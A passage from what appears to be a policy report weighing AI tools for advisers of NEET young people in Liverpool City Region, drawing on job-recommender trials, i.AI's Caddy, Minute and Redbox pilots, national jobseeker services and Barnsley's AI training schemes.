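| Weekly caseworker meetings, France | Young graduates | 2.5 points more in stable jobs than neighbours, about 0.4 after displacement |
| Contact with former jobseekers | Unemployed people | 6 points more in work |

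Personal support usually had a larger effect on the people who took it up than software did, but software can be worthwhile with a much smaller effect. The Edinburgh tool cost £20,000 to design, and its developers expected almost no extra cost for each new user. At the top French rate, that money would pay for caseworkers to help about a dozen graduates into lasting work. The partners could justify a recommender on these grounds, provided they do not use it as a reason to cut adviser numbers.

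### Young people who are not looking for work

The results are most relevant to unemployed NEET young people, many of whom have less work experience than the participants in the larger trials but otherwise resemble them. The French graduates are a poorer comparison because they had at least two years of higher education, and few NEET young people in the UK have a degree.

The trials provide very little evidence about the inactive majority, partly because the software depended on people already searching for work. The Swedish recommender could make suggestions only to people who had opened at least three adverts in the previous 30 days. In Edinburgh, people had to name an occupation they wanted. Danish jobseekers saw the advice because they had to log in to keep their benefits, but many inactive young people don't claim benefits.

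Sending inactive NEET young people a link would probably achieve almost nothing. Liverpool City Region has about 13,600 of them if the national proportions apply. If i.AI emailed each one the name of an employer and they responded as the French jobseekers did, the emails would produce about 136 extra applications and one job. The real response would probably be lower, because the French participants had registered as looking for work.

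A tool for this group should be able to suggest steps other than applying for jobs, such as getting treatment for anxiety or taking a short course, and the partners should measure whether young people take those steps. They could count how many reply to an adviser, visit a college or are still on a course three months later. None of the large trials of automated advice measured these outcomes.

An adviser may use the software better than the young person could alone. For example, the adviser could go through its suggestions in a meeting, rule out any that would worsen an illness and ring a college about the most promising course. The combined group in Kenya is the closest test of this, but everyone in that trial is already looking for work.

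## How earlier AI tools in British public services have performed

i.AI has already built one tool for advisers. Caddy helps Citizens Advice staff to answer questions about benefits, debt, housing and similar problems, so it is the closest thing in the unit's record to what a Liverpool adviser might get. It is also one of the survivors. By August 2025 i.AI had built 22 AI prototypes, of which 11 had reached a test version known as an alpha or beta, according to GDS's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars Programme* (2025).

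| Tool | What it does | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caddy | Drafts answers for Citizens Advice advisers | In use at more than 40 local offices |
| Minute | Transcribes and summarises meetings | A government department is adapting it for councils |
| Consult | Sorts replies to public consultations into themes | Due to open to all central departments from 2027 |
| Redbox | Answers civil servants' questions about their documents | Retired, though one department runs its own version |
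| Extract | Turns old planning documents into digital data | Number of councils using it unclear |

### Caddy

An adviser on the phone with a client types a question into the office's existing chat program. The software identifies the topic and searches approved guidance from Citizens Advice and GOV.UK. A language model then drafts an answer and cites the source of each part. A supervisor approves or corrects the draft before the adviser uses it. According to Stanford Law School, Citizens Advice set these rules at the start and also required that clients always speak to a human.

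Citizens Advice piloted Caddy, an AI tool that drafts answers for advisers, in six offices for four to six weeks, and i.AI has published early results from a randomised trial. i.AI's summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80 per cent of the drafts were good enough to pass to advisers unchanged, and that a checked answer took about four minutes to arrive. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

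The last figure is based on advisers' own reports of whether they had resolved the problem, in the more than 1,000 calls covered by UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Advisers who feel more confident are probably also more likely to think they have solved the problem. Somebody would have had to contact clients some weeks later to find out whether they had kept their homes or got the right benefit.

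The supervisor's check matters a great deal when one draft in five needs changes. An office that asked Caddy 50 questions a day would get about ten such drafts, and a more confident adviser may be less likely to query a mistake. Caddy is also supposed to reduce demands on supervisors, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025). It can do that if reading a draft takes less time than answering from scratch. But a supervisor with a long queue might start approving drafts unread, so Liverpool's partners would need to track how often supervisors change them. If young people used a chatbot directly, there would be no supervisor or adviser to catch its errors.

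Caddy had another advantage that Liverpool may lack, because Citizens Advice already had a large body of reliable guidance, much of it about rules that are the same across the country. A Liverpool adviser might want to know which electrician's course starts in January, accepts someone without a maths GCSE and is near a bus route from Kirkby. i.AI could reuse much of Caddy's design to answer that, but somebody would have to collect the local information and update it whenever a college changed its plans.

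Caddy has spread well by the standards of government pilots. i.AI's *Building better frontline services* reports 90 per cent approval among advisers and more than 70 further offices waiting for the tool, with the aim of reaching all 250 in England and Wales. If i.AI chose at random which waiting offices got Caddy first, it could compare how many clients came back with the same problem at offices with and without it.

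### Minute and the councils

Minute records a meeting, transcribes it and writes a summary in a set format, such as the one a social worker needs for an assessment. When i.AI offered councils a free six-week trial in 2025, 52 applied, i.AI chose 25 and 22 went ahead. More than 400 staff took part, according to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. Some said the tool halved the time they spent on notes, and one council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping some meetings by up to 90 per cent. Transcribing a meeting cost about 50p, and the total running cost was under £3 per user a month. The councils rated their likelihood of recommending Minute at an average of 8.5 out of 10.

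These results are encouraging but mostly rest on users' own estimates. i.AI did the user research on its own product, and the association that surveyed the councils had helped to run the pilot. The councils had volunteered and picked the staff who took part, so staff elsewhere may be less keen.

Researchers from outside government, Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, have examined Magic Notes, a similar commercial product that 85 councils use. They analysed its use by 91 staff in three councils and interviewed 11 social care professionals. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that the summaries contained inaccuracies and assumptions, which sometimes took a long time to correct. Even a small error could do lasting harm to a young person looking for work. If a 19-year-old says that he can't work nights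 because he looks after his mother, and the summary records only that he is unwilling to do so, the next adviser may treat him as unmotivated.

The Ministry of Justice adapted Minute's code into Justice Transcribe, which it extended to 1,000 probation officers in October 2025 after a pilot in Wales, Kent, Surrey and Sussex. Early results also showed note-taking time falling by half. The housing and local government ministry is turning Minute into Local Transcribe, a product for councils. Liverpool City Region's six councils could try it for advisers' meetings without waiting for i.AI to build a tool.

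### Redbox, Consult and Extract

i.AI ran Redbox for a shorter time and retired it in December 2025. The Department for Business and Trade had set up its own copy within a month in 2024, with help from joint workshops, a staff secondment and shared code. By the time i.AI retired Redbox, the department had changed its copy enough to carry on alone. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department renamed the tool and replaced the blank chat box with functions for particular jobs, such as checking the argument in advice to ministers. A department without its own engineers would probably have had to give up the tool.

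The evaluation of Redbox took much longer than the trial. In November 2024, *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* (Laing, 2024) described promising early results from the first users. The department then ran a formal trial from December 2024 to March 2025 and evaluated it itself. Its successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, published the report, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), on 28 September 2026. By then i.AI had retired Redbox and ministers had abolished the department that ran the trial. If the Liverpool evaluation took as long, its results would arrive well after the partners had decided whether to keep the tools.

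Consult and Extract are less relevant to Liverpool because they process documents, and staff can check their output against the originals. i.AI first tested Consult on a live consultation in February 2025 and has published an evaluation that used replies to the Scottish Government's consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Government Digital Service has reported early time savings from Extract.

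### Time saved and people helped

i.AI tracks the same six things for all its tools: time saved, quality of output, user satisfaction, running costs, number of users and potential reach. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) allows teams to add others, but none of the standard six shows what happened to the people whom a service exists to help. A Liverpool tool could do well on all of them without one more young person starting a course.

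Saving time doesn't always improve a service. The Department for Business and Trade tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 1,000 staff and found small time savings on most tasks but no evidence that these had raised productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Morrall, 2025) describes the department's plan to watch colleagues do the same task with and without Copilot, rather than rely only on what users told it.

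*Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found Copilot saved its staff an average of 19 minutes a day. The trial involved 3,549 people in central office roles and no jobcentre staff. The DWP's report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 Trial*, focused on time, job satisfaction and the quality of work. If a Liverpool adviser saved as much time, they would gain about 95 minutes a week, enough for three half-hour conversations with young people, but they might spend it on other paperwork instead.

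The government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises teams to set out these steps early, along with the assumptions behind them and the possible harms. For an adviser's tool, the partners would need to measure at least whether it saves time, whether advisers use that time to see more young people, and whether those young people then start and stay in work or education. If the tool failed, the partners could then identify which step had gone wrong.

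The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of an AI housing chatbot that assesses a person's situation, gives advice from trusted sources and drafts letters to landlords or the council. The trial aims to find out whether using the chatbot reduces the number of people whom councils have a legal duty to help because of homelessness. A Liverpool trial could likewise measure outcomes by counting the young people in work or education, as long as it included enough of them.

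i.AI's experience also offers a warning about the comparison group. In some of its trials, staff who were supposed to work without a tool borrowed colleagues' laptops to use it. i.AI suggests assigning whole teams to have the tool or wait for it, so that people with and without it don't sit side by side. It also suggests evaluating a frozen version while engineers keep improving another. In Liverpool, where the engineers will sit with the advisers and respond to their requests, the frozen version may be the harder of the two to arrange.

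### The government's other tools for jobseekers

The Liverpool project will have to fit alongside several national services. On 27 January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, would help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. According to Anthropic, the assistant would first help people find work, get training and understand what support is available. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reported that Anthropic's engineers are working with officials so that the government can eventually run the system itself. MLex's *Anthropic to create AI assistant to help UK jobseekers* (2026) said only that the pilot would start later in the year, and it is unclear whether it had begun by early December.

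In June 2026 the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced an AI work assistant that he called a "job centre in your pocket". It would help people find jobs and write CVs at any hour, and the government planned to try it online for three months, according to The Guardian's *Have you used the UK government's new jobs AI tool?* HRreview's *'Job centre in your pocket' plan raises questions over role of AI* adds that it would help people understand their skills. If the trial began when it was announced, it would have ended in September, but its results and the tool's relationship to Anthropic's assistant are unclear.

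A more general assistant, GOV.UK Chat, is further along. It runs on Claude and uses official information to answer questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that in two pilots with more than 10,000 users, the system withstood all 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful answer. Since May 2026, people who sign in to the GOV.UK app have been able to opt in to the chatbot (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). The app had 563,000 registered users at the time. This is good evidence that the government can run a public chatbot safely at scale. But advising a 17-year-old on whether to leave college is harder than explaining how to apply for free childcare, because the right answer depends on the person.

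DWP has also built Work Hub, a website that brings together its tools for jobseekers. Its designers reviewed more than 120 research and data reports and divided jobseekers into four groups by how confident they were and how much they were doing to find work. They then tested a homepage where people choose a statement that fits them, such as having applied for many jobs without success. *How user-centred design shaped a new jobs and careers homepage* (2026) reports that users navigated it easily and that it did much better than a page listing the tools. The test did not measure whether anyone found work. Work Hub may help young people in the "stuck and overwhelmed" group, but only if they visit the site.

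Work Hub is part of a new Jobs and Careers Service. According to *Jobs and careers service*, DWP ran a test in Wakefield in April 2025 of how to identify people suited to online help, and planned to launch the combined service in England in October 2026. The face-to-face part of the National Careers Service moved to DWP on 1 October. The National Careers Service website still lets people explore careers, assess their skills and find courses, but it no longer offers online chat with an adviser. The website's description of the changes does not mention AI. People under 18 who are NEET can contact DWP's careers advisers directly, while those still at school or college must ask their school or college.

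An adviser in Knowsley may therefore be able to recommend Work Hub, GOV.UK Chat, the old careers site and eventually Anthropic's assistant before i.AI builds anything. Another general job-search chatbot would add little. The national tools are less likely to show which local training provider has a place free next week, or to reach someone who has stopped looking for work, so i.AI's engineers would do better to work on those problems.

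The Independent reported that DWP had also shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including A-cubed, intended for the work coaches who advise people in jobcentres, and Aigent, which would have summarised evidence for decisions on disability benefit. Not long before, DWP had presented both as examples of AI's potential. Dropping weak prototypes is sensible, but the reversal is a reason for Liverpool's councils to wait for results before they reorganise a service around a promising demonstration.

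### Barnsley's alternative

In Barnsley, which the government named the UK's first "Tech Town" in February 2026, ministers are paying to teach residents to use AI themselves. Since September, the Getting Job Ready with AI pilot has offered jobseekers help using AI to look for suitable roles, improve CVs and practise interview questions, and Jobcentres refer people to it. A second scheme, the AI Career Launchpad, will provide six months of training linked to a Level 4 apprenticeship, roughly the level of the first year of a degree, with paid work placements. The scheme is worth more than £400,000, and other colleges will be able to use its curriculum for free, according to the Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026).

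In November, four further projects received a share of more than £800,000. They will provide training for hospital and social care staff, 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms, 20 small businesses, and 100 residents, including young people and women returning to work (Cabinet Office, *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders*, 2026).

This approach avoids many of Liverpool's difficulties. A college can teach someone to use a chatbot without linking records or giving them a risk score, and the person keeps the skill after the funding ends. However, the jobseekers' pilot is for people already comfortable with everyday technology, which excludes some of those who most need help. It could also lead to more applications for the same jobs. The Launchpad's paid placements look more promising because they give people work experience as well as skills,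 but they will cost more per person.

None of the Barnsley schemes has run long enough to show whether it gets people into lasting work. The two places could still learn from each other. If Liverpool's tool gave a young person a list of options, a short course could teach them how to question the list and check its details.

### Why a good pilot can stop there

The councils in the Minute pilot lost the most time on approvals. Of the 22, three finished their internal checks within two weeks, ten took two to four weeks and nine took more than a month, including two that took more than two months. They asked similar questions about data protection and security but worded them differently, and many began by writing their own privacy and equality assessments. If Liverpool City Region's six councils each had the same chance of delay, and their delays were unrelated, all six would have about a 4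 per cent chance of finishing within a month. Their checks would probably take longer than those for Minute, because linked records about teenagers are more sensitive than most meeting notes.

Sharing paperwork helped the councils that tried Minute. Wokingham, which had tried it early, gave the others its privacy and equality assessments to adapt, and 81 per cent of councils said working as a group had helped them with approvals and preparation. Liverpool's councils could go further by writing one assessment together and having their data protection officers comment on the same draft.

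Old or incompatible computer systems also caused problems. Three councils that i.AI had selected dropped out, for reasons including too few staff to test the tool, fatigue from trying several AI products at once, and security arrangements that clashed with Minute's. Nearly two-thirds of the participating councils called staff skills at least a moderate barrier, and one reported that some staff "didn't know what a 'browser' was". A tool that opens inside a program advisers already use, as Caddy does, should need less training.

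Poor data can stop a tool before it reaches a pilot. i.AI set out to build Medguard to help pharmacists spot dangerous prescriptions, but limits in the data made this unworkable, so it turned the project into a study of real NHS records. Across 277 cases reviewed by experts, the AI caught every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms for 17 per cent of patients. It both found all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in fewer than half of the cases, mainly because it reasoned badly about the individual patient's circumstances. i.AI deserves credit for publishing these failures. If Liverpool's joined records also prove too poor, the partners should be willing to say so by the spring and spend the remaining months on guidance.

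Tools also need maintenance once they are in wide use. DWP has used software to look for fraudulent claims for Universal Credit advances since 2021. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that DWP admitted after nearly five years that the software "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and needed retraining. A risk score for young people would need similar maintenance.

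### Who would keep the tools running

Minute's running costs suggest that the computing would be cheap. Even if the region had the 440 or so advisers that Milburn's guarantee might require, £3 a month for each would total less than £16,000 a year. A tool that searched many records would cost more, but the larger expense would be engineers to fix faults, update the data and respond to changes in the law.

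Most councils do not want to run Minute themselves. When the Local Government Association asked the 22 councils how they would like to keep using it, 41 per cent preferred central government to host it, 9 per cent preferred another council, 23 per cent wanted a managed version of the open code, and the rest had no clear preference. None chose a commercial host. i.AI published the code that October, but one council said it lacked the skills to run it. Publishing the Liverpool code would let other regions inspect and copy it, but most would still need somebody to run it for them.

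i.AI's surviving tools each found a permanent home in an organisation with a reason to keep them: Citizens Advice for Caddy, two ministries for versions of Minute, and the trade department for its version of Redbox. Liverpool's tools have no such home yet. The Combined Authority is the obvious candidate for an adviser's tool built on local courses and vacancies, while DWP would be better placed to run anything meant for the whole country. If the partners leave the choice until the last months, they may find that the tool runs on systems the new owner can't support.

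Placing engineers beside front-line staff could improve the tools and make the handover easier. When i.AI's staff joined the councils' fortnightly calls, they learned that people were using the planning-meeting template to record other long discussions, and they began to make the templates more flexible. They released a second version of Minute before the pilot ended. An engineer who spends a day with a youth adviser in Halton could learn just as quickly, for example, that the adviser spends the morning ringing colleges to ask which courses still have places, and could build a tool for that first.

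The engineers risk tailoring the tool too closely to the people they sit with. When councils asked i.AI for templates tailored to their own needs, it found that it could not scale so many versions. A tool shaped by one team in Halton might not suit advisers in Liverpool, let alone Cornwall. The engineers could reduce this risk by moving between the six councils and adding features that at least two or three of them want. The Combined Authority should also assign at least one of its own permanent engineers to work with the i.AI engineers from January, so that someone who understands the code is still there when i.AI leaves.
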